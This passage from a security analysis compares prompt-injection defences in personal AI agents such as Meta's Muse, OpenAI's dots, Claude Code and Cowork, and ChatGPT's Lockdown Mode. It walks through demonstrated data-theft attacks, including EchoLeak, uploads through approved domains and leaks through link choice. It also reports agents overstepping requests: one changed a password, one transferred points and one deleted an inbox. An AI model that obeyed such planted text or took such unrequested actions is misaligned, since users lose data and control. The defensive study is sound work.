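3. The model may recognise the injection and ignore it, as Meta has trained it to do.
4. If the model obeys, it asks the mail service to forward the messages, using a stand-in credential.
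5. The Sentinel receives the request and either lets it through or halts it.

The second and third stages rely on models. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledged that Muse Spark, an earlier model, was susceptible to adaptive prompt injection when it worked as an agent. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta has since introduced the Muse Wonder models, which help agents remember details and handle complex tasks. Spark's weakness is therefore little evidence of how often such attacks succeed now. The fourth stage stops nothing, because the stand-in works for any message the user could send.

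The remaining check is the Sentinel. If it holds every message to an unknown recipient until the user agrees, a fixed limit stops the theft. If it holds only messages that seem suspicious, the user depends on its judgement. Mathrubhumi's report that it halts emails suggests the first kind of check, but the description of it as an agent suggests the second. Muse's advertised work also makes a prompt for every message unlikely. An agent that negotiates with a seller has to write, probably several times, to someone its user may never have contacted, and it would be much less convenient if the user had to read each offer.

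Meta could reconcile the two by having the agent ask the user for approval once for each new correspondent. After the user approved the seller's address, the agent could negotiate freely with that seller but would still have to ask before writing to an attacker. This would count as separation under the definitions used here, although a dishonest seller could still try to extract private details during the conversation.

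The Sentinel also has to interpret the contents of the requests it inspects. When Muse forwards an email, the request goes first to the user's own mail provider, as it would for a legitimate message. The attacker's address is inside the request, so a filter that checks only the network destination misses it. Meta worked with service providers on Muse's original connectors, so it knows the format of those requests and can look for the recipient. Muse can also write its own connectors for other services. Meta's engineers may never have seen the requests those connectors produce, which makes it harder to write a fixed rule and more tempting to use a model.

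The problem is even harder when an action happens long after the instruction that caused it. Muse runs scheduled jobs, builds its own tools and edits itself. An attacker could send an email telling it to add a harmless-looking weekly task, as in the memory attacks that Xu and colleagues tested on Nanobot. The Sentinel would check the eventual message but might not have the email that led to it. A rule about recipients would work just as well a week later, but a classifier that compares an action with its context would need a record of where the task came from.

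### Muse and the Rule of Two

By a simple count, Muse exceeds the limit of two capabilities that Meta set in 2025. Splitting its work into sessions would not bring it within the limit while it handles the inbox, because incoming mail is already both private and untrusted. To comply by removing a capability, Muse would have to stop sending mail and making changes in any session where it had read incoming mail.

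Muse can therefore comply with the rule only through its exception, which allows all three capabilities under human approval or some other reliable validation. The Sentinel and the approvals that go with it broadly fit that description, but whether they are reliable in the strict sense depends on how the Sentinel treats unknown recipients. The more Muse does unattended, the more it depends on a loose reading of the exception, in which a model's judgement counts as validation. Muse most likely relies on that reading for at least some of its correspondence.

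Meta's promises have changed too. The Rule of Two was supposed to reduce the severity of attacks deterministically. Sheasha writes that Muse will still make mistakes, but that Meta expects them to be much less frequent and to cause much less damage. That is a reasonable aim for a product, and the isolated cell and hidden passwords support it, but it is a weaker promise because mistakes can become much less frequent while some users still lose private data.

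Meta's public bounty programme pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for the most serious reports. The top sum is for an escape from the virtual machine, according to Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*. The higher reward makes sense because an escape could expose Meta's own systems and many customers at once. However, an injection that works on one user may well work on thousands who have the same agent and default settings. Separate machines prevent one hijacked agent from reading another's data, but an attacker could still hijack both with the same email.

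### Faults found before the launch

Meta's staff had used Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". *The agent was told to take the keys* (Churchill, 2026) summarises three examples that The Information reported. An employee connected a Gmail account and later found that the agent had changed the password on one of their accounts. In another test, it sent an email that nobody had requested. In a third, it was told to make a booking but instead transferred Chase Travel points to a hospitality account.

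None of these reports mentions an attacker, and the Rule of Two is not meant to prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes. But the limits that would stop a hijacked agent would also have helped here. If the software had required the user's approval for password changes and transfers of points, the user could have blocked them whether the agent had misread a request or obeyed a stranger. Mathrubhumi reports that tests before the launch also found prompt injections that occasionally got past the guardrails. Meta found these faults while the product was still in development and had time to add controls.

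In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers also found several ways for an agent to break out of its virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user access sensitive internal databases, according to internal documents and a Meta employee who spoke to Koebler. One flaw was related to a weakness in Linux's virtualisation software that had become public in July. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

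The repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a few weeks. The engineers limited which parts of Meta's systems Muse could reach and which network addresses its host machines could connect to. The employee called some of the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers expected a massive data breach. This account comes from one anonymous person. Meta found these flaws before customers arrived, and a rush to fix flaws before a large launch is not unusual.

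### Dots and the websites they may open

OpenAI announced dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Altman compared delegating to a dot with delegating to a capable engineer or a chief of staff. A chief of staff needs all three capabilities. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026) reports that dots use a computer and connected apps on their own initiative to research, draft documents and write software.

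Like Muse, each dot has its own computer. Its browser runs on OpenAI's machines, so a malicious download does not land on the user's laptop. The user gives the dot goals and defines what it may do on its own. On 2 December OpenAI made dots, which had been on its more expensive plans, available to adults on ChatGPT Plus. The same update let dots sign in to websites with saved logins.

In *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), Xcelcor checked OpenAI's help pages the next day and found a setting that closely resembles a separation rule. With "Always ask" selected, the dot needs the user's permission before it opens each new site. Xcelcor advises readers to keep this setting, which suggests that it is the default. OpenAI advises against the alternative, "Always allow".

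The condition depends only on whether a site is new. If a hostile page told the dot to open an address that contains the user's private data and leads to the attacker's site, the dot would have to ask the user first, however persuasive the page was. The user could still say yes, and someone who has asked for a comparison of twenty hotels may already have approved many unfamiliar sites. Such frequent prompts make the reflex approvals that worry Meta's executives more likely.

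An attacker can also leak private text through a site the user has approved, such as a forum or document-sharing service, by getting the dot to post it there. The setting restricts which sites the browser can visit but not what the dot does on them. It also may not cover email the dot sends through a connected app, because the dot can send it without opening a website.

### Sign-ins, payments and the takeover

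Dots handle passwords much as Muse does. OpenAI says that passwords kept in the password manager 1Password never reach the model. The user checks the website's address and approves the login in 1Password. A user can also type a password into a special form that passes it straight to the browser. Neither method protects a password that the user pastes into the conversation or leaves in a document.

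After the login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the user approves access once rather than at each visit. That approval does not cover what the dot may do there later, after reading a stranger's message. It is closer to approving a tool's next use, an approach that leaked data in Dongol's examples, than to approving an exact message.

OpenAI requires users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and Xcelcor reports that OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or booking. A takeover is a strong form of separation because the agent lacks the capability altogether. It would have prevented the password change in Meta's tests.

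Much depends on whether the website or the dot's model has to detect a payment that needs the user's approval. A bank's website can require a code from the user's phone even if the dot has mistaken a transfer for something else. If the model has to recognise the payment and ask the user first, some payments will go through without approval, as they did in OpenAI's workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra.

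### Custom Rules and the check before a dot acts

OpenAI's safety description for dots also lists Custom Rules, which record a user's preferences about what the dot may do, and a separate check before it acts. Either could be a good place to enforce a fixed limit. For example, a user might write "never email anyone outside my contacts". That rule stops the stranger's attack every time if the mail software compares each recipient with the address book. But if the dot or a reviewing model reads the rule and tries to comply, an attacker can try to persuade it not to.

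A separate check is likewise only as strong as its method. A second model like the one behind Codex's Auto-review would catch many attacks. But because it would be an action classifier, the dot would stay on the erosion side of the test unless something fixed backed it up.

On the email test, a dot's protection therefore depends on the channel. A new user who connects a mail account gets firm protection for money transfers and probably for visits to unknown websites. Xcelcor does not list sending mail among the actions that need approval. If OpenAI leaves ordinary correspondence to the dot and the separate check, only the judgement of models would stop a stranger's email from making the dot send mail. OpenAI says its defences against hidden instructions reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it".

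Memory is a further weakness. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and users currently cannot view, edit or delete the dot's individual memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops the sharing but does not remove the memories the dot already has. If a prompt injection planted a false memory, such as a new email address for the user's accountant, the user could not check for it. The user might notice an email to that address in the activity view, which lists each step the dot takes, but possibly only after it was sent. To deal with the false memory, the user could only pause the dot or delete it entirely.

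### Google, Microsoft and Apple

In December 2025 Google's Chrome team described a design for letting its Gemini model act inside the browser. The design is closer to those in the research literature than Muse or dots is. One model reads pages and proposes actions, and a second, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes any that don't serve the user's goal. The critic sees a description of the proposed action but not the page's raw text, so an attacker can't put instructions to it directly. This resolves part of AWS's objection to model-based checks.

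Chrome also keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. The browser enforces the lists, so a hostile page cannot simply send the agent to an unrelated site where the user is logged in. But models help decide which sites go on the lists, so the limit still depends partly on model output. The browser asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. The agent is supposed to ask before it pays for something or sends a message. Google may have changed this design in the year since.

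In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a different approach in Windows, which gives each agent its own user account and a separate desktop. The feature is off until an administrator enables it. Windows can then restrict the agent's access to folders as it does for people who share a computer. Microsoft warned that text hidden in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions. Separate accounts limit which files an agent compromised in this way can steal, but they do little to protect the files it needs for its task.

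Since 2022, app developers have used Apple's App Intents framework to declare which actions Siri may take in their apps, and they can require the user to confirm an action or unlock the device first. The declared actions resemble the menu of permitted actions in FIDES. A hostile message can't make Siri take an action that no developer has declared. But if the menu includes sending a message and the developer hasn't required confirmation, the menu alone won't prevent a leak.

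### OpenClaw's user-made limits

OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers or rented servers. The user chooses the model, the accounts and the tools, so OpenClaw can have one capability or all three. Cheng and Tsao built their separate reader and actor on OpenClaw, and a user who wants strict separation could give the reader no sending tool.

Few people will do that unprompted. When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, its sandbox was optional and off by default. Its default for direct messages was sensible. An unknown person who wrote to the agent received a pairing code, and the agent ignored the message until the owner approved that person. But emails and web pages that the agent opens as part of its work do not go through pairing, so a stranger can still put orders to the agent in them.

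Without a vendor to run a Sentinel, the agent's safety depends on the user's skill, which is not always enough. Gizmodo mentions that OpenClaw deleted the inbox of one of Meta's safety leaders. A company can make an agent safer because it has engineers to build what OpenClaw lacks, as OpenAI has done for its own persistent agents. A home user who connects a mail account and changes nothing else will probably have only the model's judgement to control whether and how the agent replies to a stranger's email.

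### What a published design leaves unknown

Meta could describe each Muse as isolated from Meta's infrastructure both before and after its engineers closed the escape routes, because the design was the same, but only the later version of the software carried it out. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a chain of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a Muse user's private chats. A diagram of the design with a cell, a vault and a checkpoint does not show such mistakes in the code.

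Configuration matters as much. Two companies can use the same checkpoint and get opposite results if one holds every message to a new recipient and the other holds only those that score above a threshold. The second company can change its threshold overnight without altering the published design. Sheasha describes Muse as it was at launch and says Meta will make changes as threats develop.

Users change the settings too. A dot set to "Always ask" has very different protection from one set to "Always allow". Without figures on how many people choose each setting, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is typical. Outsiders also can't tell how many approval prompts a typical user sees.

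The security expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but does not trust Muse or dots with his email, bank details or health records. He believes their makers rushed them to market without enough security. His caution is understandable given the faults already found, but it is a judgement of the risk rather than a measurement. A better way to assess the risk would be to connect each agent to newly created accounts, keep the default settings, and send it a few hundred messages written by attackers who had practised on it. The testers could then count how often private mail leaked, and record whether a fixed rule, a model or the user stopped each failed attack.

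The table compares the products as far as their designs allow. The entries for Chrome and OpenClaw describe the products as they were in late 2025 and early 2026. The last row shows the likely result when a stranger asks for private mail by email.

| | Muse | Dots | Gemini in Chrome | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | All three once the user connects mail | All three once the user connects mail | All three on sites where the user is logged in | Whatever the user grants, often all three |
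| **Limits outside the model** | Separate machine, isolated cell, hidden credentials, compulsory route through the Sentinel | Separate computer, hidden saved passwords, permission for new sites under "Always ask" | Lists of sites the agent may read or use, hidden saved passwords | Pairing for unknown senders; optional sandbox |
| **Left to a model's judgement** | Detection of injections; probably some of the Sentinel's decisions | Resistance to injections; probably the separate check and some requests for approval | The critic's veto; part of the choice of sites | Most decisions, unless the user adds limits |
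| **Needs the user** | Sensitive actions that the Sentinel halts, reportedly including transfers and purchases | Logins, payments and bookings; takeover for password changes and money transfers | Sensitive sites and saved logins; purchases and messages if the agent asks as intended | Whatever the user has configured |
| **The stranger's email** | Separation if the Sentinel holds all mail to unknown recipients; otherwise erosion | Probably erosion for mail, separation for new websites | Erosion if the model decides when to ask about a message | Erosion under the default settings |

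## How restrictions in Claude and ChatGPT changed as people used them

The release histories of Claude and ChatGPT show which way the defaults are moving, because Anthropic and OpenAI have changed the products' restrictions several times since 2025. Anthropic's history is more useful because the company has published figures on how people responded to its restrictions. Those figures help explain why Claude Code went from requiring approval for almost every action to rarely requiring it.

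### Claude Code's move from prompts to a classifier

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to write a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic relied on customers to judge what a command would do, since most were developers who could read it. Apart from gaps such as the `ping` command, no data could leave the computer without a person's approval, so the product kept the three capabilities separate.

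Within weeks Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced its first remedy, a sandbox, in October. Commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project's folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved domains and asks the user about new ones. The sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any login keys it found, and without the file limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

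The sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%. The operating system now enforced a boundary and users decided only about exceptions, which moved the separation without loosening it much. But a privileged process outside the sandbox determines whether each command is sandboxed, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's approval can get a command to run outside it.

The sandbox was also optional, and on Linux users may have to install extra software to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Many developers instead chose a setting that turns off nearly all permission prompts without replacing them with another safeguard.

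Anthropic intended auto mode as a compromise. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a preview for Team customers and advised using it in isolated environments. It became available to everyone on 10 July and the default on most plans on 14 August. Since then Anthropic has made it the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, including those that companies buy through other cloud providers. The sandbox is still a separate setting.

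The classifier behind auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. As with Chrome's critic, this prevents a hostile page from giving the classifier instructions directly. But the classifier also has no record of where the agent's information came from, which CaMeL and FIDES are designed to track. Anthropic explains that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

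The agent can edit files inside the project without the classifier checking them, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. The classifier does check commands and web requests, but in Anthropic's early tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. A model's estimate of whether a particular use looks safe has replaced the fixed requirement to ask before using the network. Under the definitions used here, Claude Code's default went from separation to erosion in August 2026.

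Several fixed rules survived the change. A user's or company's rule forbidding an action applies in every mode, and a rule that requires a prompt still produces one in auto mode. A project's own settings file cannot switch on auto mode, so a stranger's project cannot enable it for a developer who downloads the project. Organisations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health records, still start in manual mode. Scripts that run Claude Code with nobody present also start in manual mode, and because no one is there to approve actions, the software refuses any that need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. Recent versions apply this rule more widely than earlier ones, which slightly tightens restrictions on the use that most resembles an unattended personal agent.

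### What users did with the prompts

By May 2026, Anthropic's records showed that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The two figures may cover different periods or groups of users, so the increase doesn't establish that people became less careful.

A high approval rate also doesn't prove carelessness, since most of what a programming agent proposes is harmless and an attentive developer would approve nearly all of it. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual requests, which is a better clue. Even this gap overstates the difference in vigilance, because people often reject plans they consider safe when they want the work done another way. The strongest evidence of inattention is still the study of 1,053 testers, most of whom approved a plainly harmful command.

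Settings files show more clearly what developers wanted. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed everything that runs through a general interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete or upload files just as easily. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

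About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In those sessions, users had removed the separation before Anthropic changed any default.

Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. The Decoder reports that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic found that experienced users did so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent was making a mistake.

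That is a sensible way to supervise an agent that might misunderstand a task, because a misunderstanding usually develops over several steps. It is much weaker against theft, because a single network request can send out a password file before a developer notices anything odd. It also doesn't work when an agent runs overnight with nobody watching.

Anthropic defends the new default by comparing it with these habits. A strict rule protects nobody if people switch it off, and a classifier is a clear improvement over no checks. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because fatigue was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

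But the new default did not automatically apply to the people who most needed it, because anyone who had already chosen a different starting mode kept it. Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore mainly affected people who had left the manual prompts on, some of whom were reading them. Anthropic admits that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

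Productivity was a motive as well as safety. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at companies that adopted it complete about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). Those users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway, but a company that sells an agent for its output will still take such a figure into account. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, has agents in auto mode run experiments overnight and deliver finished changes by morning. Requiring someone to stay up and approve commands would defeat the purpose of running them overnight.

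### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to office work, in January 2026. Its users can't be expected to recognise a destructive command, so Anthropic decided that asking them to approve one would be pointless and that the product needed a boundary that was always on.

The first version ran in a full virtual machine on the user's computer. On the computer's disk, Claude could see only the folder the user had selected and a settings folder. Login details stayed in the computer's password store. For each session, the virtual machine received a limited token that Anthropic could revoke separately. The agent loop, in which the model proposes an action and software carries it out, also ran inside the virtual machine. Unlike Claude Code, this version had no process outside the virtual machine that could grant an exception.

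While the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Claude could not respond if the machine failed to start, so it could not help the user fix the problem. By May, Anthropic had moved the loop onto the user's computer, leaving the code that Claude writes and runs inside the virtual machine. It also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software. These had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and had broken when it was updated, and some could not work there because they needed a database or another program on the user's computer.

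The virtual machine still confines the code, so Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal effect on security. But Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* shows that in these local sessions Claude's file edits and web requests also happen outside the virtual machine, where an application-level permission system controls them. In Anthropic's experience, well-tested isolation software holds up, and failures occur in the parts its engineers build themselves. Moving file edits and web requests from isolation software to a custom permission system therefore modestly loosens the restrictions.

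Isolation also annoyed some of the customers who might have valued it most. Corporate security teams use software that monitors every program on an employee's computer, but it could not see into the virtual machine. Anthropic offered them logs of past activity, which don't allow live monitoring.

Anthropic then reversed course and moved Cowork into its own cloud, where it began to run in July and where new tasks on individual plans have run since 6 October. The agent loop and the code are together again inside one sandbox, which Anthropic creates for each session and destroys when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach the user's home or office network. Everything the code sends must pass through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, and the tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox. The boundary around the computer is now tighter than in the version Anthropic abandoned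 in the spring.

Over the same months, Claude gained ways to act that do not pass through the boundary. Anthropic's *Release notes* list scheduled tasks in February and computer use in March, which lets Claude click and type in the user's own applications. In July, the Microsoft 365 connector, which could previously only search and read, became able to send email if a company's administrators allow it. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, a proactive agent, in October, and Claude could read linked bank accounts in November.

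Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. The network limits do not cover web search, connected tools or the Chrome extension, and computer use has no sandbox. A separate, fixed limit allows the web-fetch tool to open only search results and addresses that the user has shared. Anthropic narrowed the tool's access to these after a researcher showed that Claude could leak data by following links.

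Suppose a user connects a mail account with permission to send, and a stranger's message tells Claude to forward private mail. Cowork's sandbox can protect the user's computer very well, but its network list doesn't apply here because Anthropic's servers make the call to the mail service. Since late October, Anthropic has been making automatic approval the default in most Claude apps, and in that mode a model reviews the action. If the user has set the sending tool to "Always allow", the model doesn't review the action unless the connector marks the tool as destructive.

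Anthropic's advice to users is stricter than its software. Its help pages say that an injection can succeed only if Claude both reads content from outside the user's trusted sources and is able to do something harmful. The separation rule survives there as advice, and users have to apply it through their own settings. Anthropic also tells them not to schedule tasks that send messages, make purchases or touch sensitive files, although such tasks are much of what people want from an agent that works while they are away.

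Some permission prompts remain. Claude still has to ask before it permanently deletes a file, except when it does so through computer use, and it asks before it uses each new application on the user's screen. The browser extension requires approval for every action on some websites. Since November 2025, the extension has also let users approve a plan once and leave Claude to carry it out within the approved limits. If people do examine plans more closely than individual steps, they may give one request at the start more thought than thirty along the way. But they approve the plan before Claude has read anything hostile, so the value of that approval depends on whether software holds Claude to the plan afterwards.

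### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI added a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, to ChatGPT without changing its ordinary behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for business, education and healthcare customers. It became available on personal accounts, including free ones, from 4 June.

Lockdown Mode closes off ways ChatGPT could send data out. Browsing uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT cannot fetch images from the web or download files for analysis, and Deep Research and agent mode are off. OpenAI disabled features entirely where it could not give strong guarantees that didn't depend on a model. Hostile text in an uploaded file can still enter a conversation and distort the answer, but there are far fewer ways for it to get data out. *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업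 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다* (송, 2026) reports that researchers found a way around the mode, which OpenAI patched on 18 September.

A user who turns on such strict separation loses agent mode, the shopping agent and the feature that works with their finances. ChatGPT therefore does not offer strict limits and a capable agent in the same conversation. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* adds that the setting does not affect the network access of Codex, the company's programming agent.

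Companies have finer control over Lockdown Mode, because their administrators choose which connected apps, and which actions in each app, remain available. OpenAI advises them to judge an action by who could see its result. Changing a record that only trusted colleagues can open is a moderate risk, while an action whose effects an attacker might observe is a high risk. An administrator who follows this advice could let an agent update an internal calendar but not write to strangers, which is a workable separation rule for an office.

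In February, OpenAI described the mode as unnecessary for most users, and its security chief said much the same in June. Willison inferred that ChatGPT without the mode does not offer robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page gives the number of people who have turned the mode on. The "millions" in the headline of TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* are people who could use it. Uptake is probably low, since the setting is off by default, removes popular features and comes with a statement that most people don't need it. Users can also suspend it for a single chat, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reported when the mode reached personal accounts.

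In the February announcement, OpenAI also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features such as Codex's internet access, which developers can limit to listed domains. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. Meta similarly promised to relax the Rule of Two when models can reliably refuse injections. Both companies treat these precautions as temporary, but neither states a measurable threshold for ending them.

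### Whether boundaries grow as approvals disappear

Claude Code's sandbox and Cowork's cloud sessions can be read as reassuring changes, in which vendors replace prompts that people ignore with boundaries that hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. The other changes fit this reading less well.

| Date | Change | Effect on separation | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code gains a sandbox | Moved from the user to the operating system | Optional |
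| January 2026 | Cowork launches in a virtual machine | Tighter than in Claude Code | Default |
| February and June 2026 | ChatGPT gains Lockdown Mode | Tightened | Optional |
| March 2026 | Claude can operate the user's own applications | Loosened | Optional |
| By May 2026 | Cowork's agent loop and local tool servers leave the virtual machine | Loosened slightly | Default |
| July 2026 | Claude's Microsoft 365 connector can send mail | Loosened | Optional; administrators must allow it |
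| August 2026 | Claude Code starts in auto mode | Loosened | Default |
| October 2026 | New Cowork tasks on individual plans run in a cloud sandbox | Tightened around the user's computer | Default |
| From late October 2026 | Most Claude apps start with automatic approval | Loosened | Default |

Claude Code made the classifier the default but not the sandbox, so users who keep the default settings no longer get permission prompts and don't have a sandbox either. Cowork sandboxes code by default, but much of what a personal agent does isn't running code, such as reading mail through one connector and sending it through another.

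The two kinds of limit also differ in how much they inconvenience customers. Few customers notice that a password stays outside a sandbox or that code runs on a separate machine. When Cowork's isolation froze the product, Anthropic changed it within months. A rule against writing to strangers gets in the way every day. OpenAI has built something close to such a rule and offers it to a minority of users, and Anthropic recommends one without enforcing it. On this evidence, vendors adopt fixed limits quickly if users won't notice them, and otherwise leave them optional.

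How far this applies to consumers is uncertain, because nearly all the usage data come from programmers, who can usually restore a damaged file from version control and have some idea what they are allowing. A person whose agent handles family mail has less technical knowledge and cannot recall a sent message, and might hold on to approval prompts longer or give up on them sooner. Anthropic notes that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code, but ten weeks later it extended automatic approval to most of its other apps.

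Anthropic can also reverse direction quickly. It can switch auto mode off from its own servers, so that new sessions start in manual mode without the user installing anything. It could restore the prompts this way soon after a serious theft, but users who had learned to click through them would still have that habit.

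## What the incident record shows

A serious theft would give Anthropic a strong reason to restore Claude Code's approval prompts, but none has been publicly reported. Nearly everything known about how prompt injections affect real products comes from researchers who attacked those products to show that it could be done. Their reports are still relevant to the separation rules, because a company that learns of a leak can either remove a capability from its agent or try to make the model harder to fool.

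### How many cases there are

Most reports describe demonstrations, in which researchers attack a product using their own accounts and then tell the vendor. Others describe attacks in the wild, in which someone planted hostile text for strangers' agents to read, whether or not any agent obeyed it. Very few describe an attack whose victims or losses anyone has counted.

Researchers have demonstrated dozens of attacks on AI products. Willison's posts on the lethal trifecta describe twelve separate flaws that could leak data from named products, starting with GitLab's assistant in May 2025 and running to Claude's web-fetch tool in July 2026. By July 2026 he had also tagged 45 posts as about data theft through prompt injection, though not every post describes a new flaw. His posts leave out many other findings. In August 2025 alone, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report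 a day on flaws in various AI tools. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents within about ten days in July 2026.

Scans of the web have found thousands of planted instructions, most of them pranks, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI systems away. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites ten verified cases with worse aims, such as fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys, but gives no loss figures for any of them.

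The February 2026 compromise of Cline, a programming agent, is the only incident with a well-documented count of its effects. It led to about 4,000 downloads of a tampered program, and even in this case nobody has reported stolen money or user data.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The security company Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June. Copilot, which answers questions using a worker's mail and files, had all three capabilities: it read email from outsiders, it could search private documents, and its answers could include links and images that contacted outside servers. A stranger could send one email, wait for the worker to ask Copilot an unrelated question, and receive private data without the worker clicking on anything.

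Two defences in Copilot failed. Classifiers screened incoming text for injections, but Aim Labs got past them with an email that seemed to address its human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot also blocked links and images from unapproved sites, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link, and the list of approved domains included a Microsoft service that would forward requests to any other site.

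A classifier-based check and a fixed rule both failed in the same attack. Engineers could find and close the gaps in the rule, but new wording could fool the classifiers again.

Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the hostile email out of its answers, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect anything. Willison mentions no victims in his account.

### Two leaks from Claude

Within days of Claude Cowork's launch in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor got files out of its virtual machine. The machine could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork needs to work. A file in the user's folder contained instructions for Claude to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it was going to an approved domain. Anthropic acknowledges that the sandbox worked perfectly and the data was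 still exfiltrated.

Anthropic added a second proxy that passes a request to its servers only if the request carries the session's own token, so an upload to someone else's account now fails. The company concluded that approving a domain also approves everything an agent can do there. Other vendors have had the same problem. By default, Google's programming tool Antigravity approved a site where anyone can collect incoming data. Salesforce's agent trusted a domain that had expired, and researchers registered it. Counting EchoLeak, four of the twelve leaks on Willison's list went through an approved domain.

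Anthropic had also been warned. In October 2025, Rehberger's *Claude Pirate* (Embrace The Red) showed that an attacker could use the same upload service to take a user's past conversations from Claude, and Anthropic did not plan to fix it. The proxy later blocked this method in Cowork, but apparently not everywhere. VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports another attack that used the upload service from an ordinary Claude chat. When that article appeared, Anthropic had fixed the injection and was still working on the rest.

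In the subtler web-fetch leak of July 2026, Claude could open only addresses the user had supplied, search results, and links on pages it had already fetched. It could not build its own addresses, which stops the usual trick of putting private data into one. The researcher Ayush Paul showed that Claude's choice of which link to open could also carry information. With a suitable set of pages, he recovered a user's name, home city and employer from what Claude remembered of past conversations. This is the branching leak from Dongol's examples, found in a real product.

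Anthropic said it had already found the vulnerability, and it paid no bounty. It fixed the problem by blocking the tool from following links on pages it had fetched, which left Claude less able to browse.

### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, found that the agent skipped this step when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this. A message to the user could still leak data if it contained an image stored on an outside server, because opening the message sent data to that server. PromptArmor used this to leak links from which an outsider could download the user's documents.

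The hostile text was five lines in an 81-line skill, a file of instructions, often downloaded from the internet, that teaches an agent how to do a task. The attack worked in all five trials, which implies a true success rate of at least 55% with 95% confidence. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted nearly all single attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, probably because the user had installed the skill and the model therefore had good reason to treat its contents as instructions. Opus 4.7 also searched more thoroughly than the automatic model setting and gave away more documents.

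PromptArmor describes the leak as a risk in the product's design, not a bug, and reports no fix. Administrators can block file downloads, but that also stops staff from opening the affected files in Word or Excel. A separate flaw let code inside the agent's sandbox exchange data with an attacker's server, even after the user had pressed stop. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, Microsoft confirmed that it had mitigated this flaw eight weeks after the report.

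### The Cline compromise

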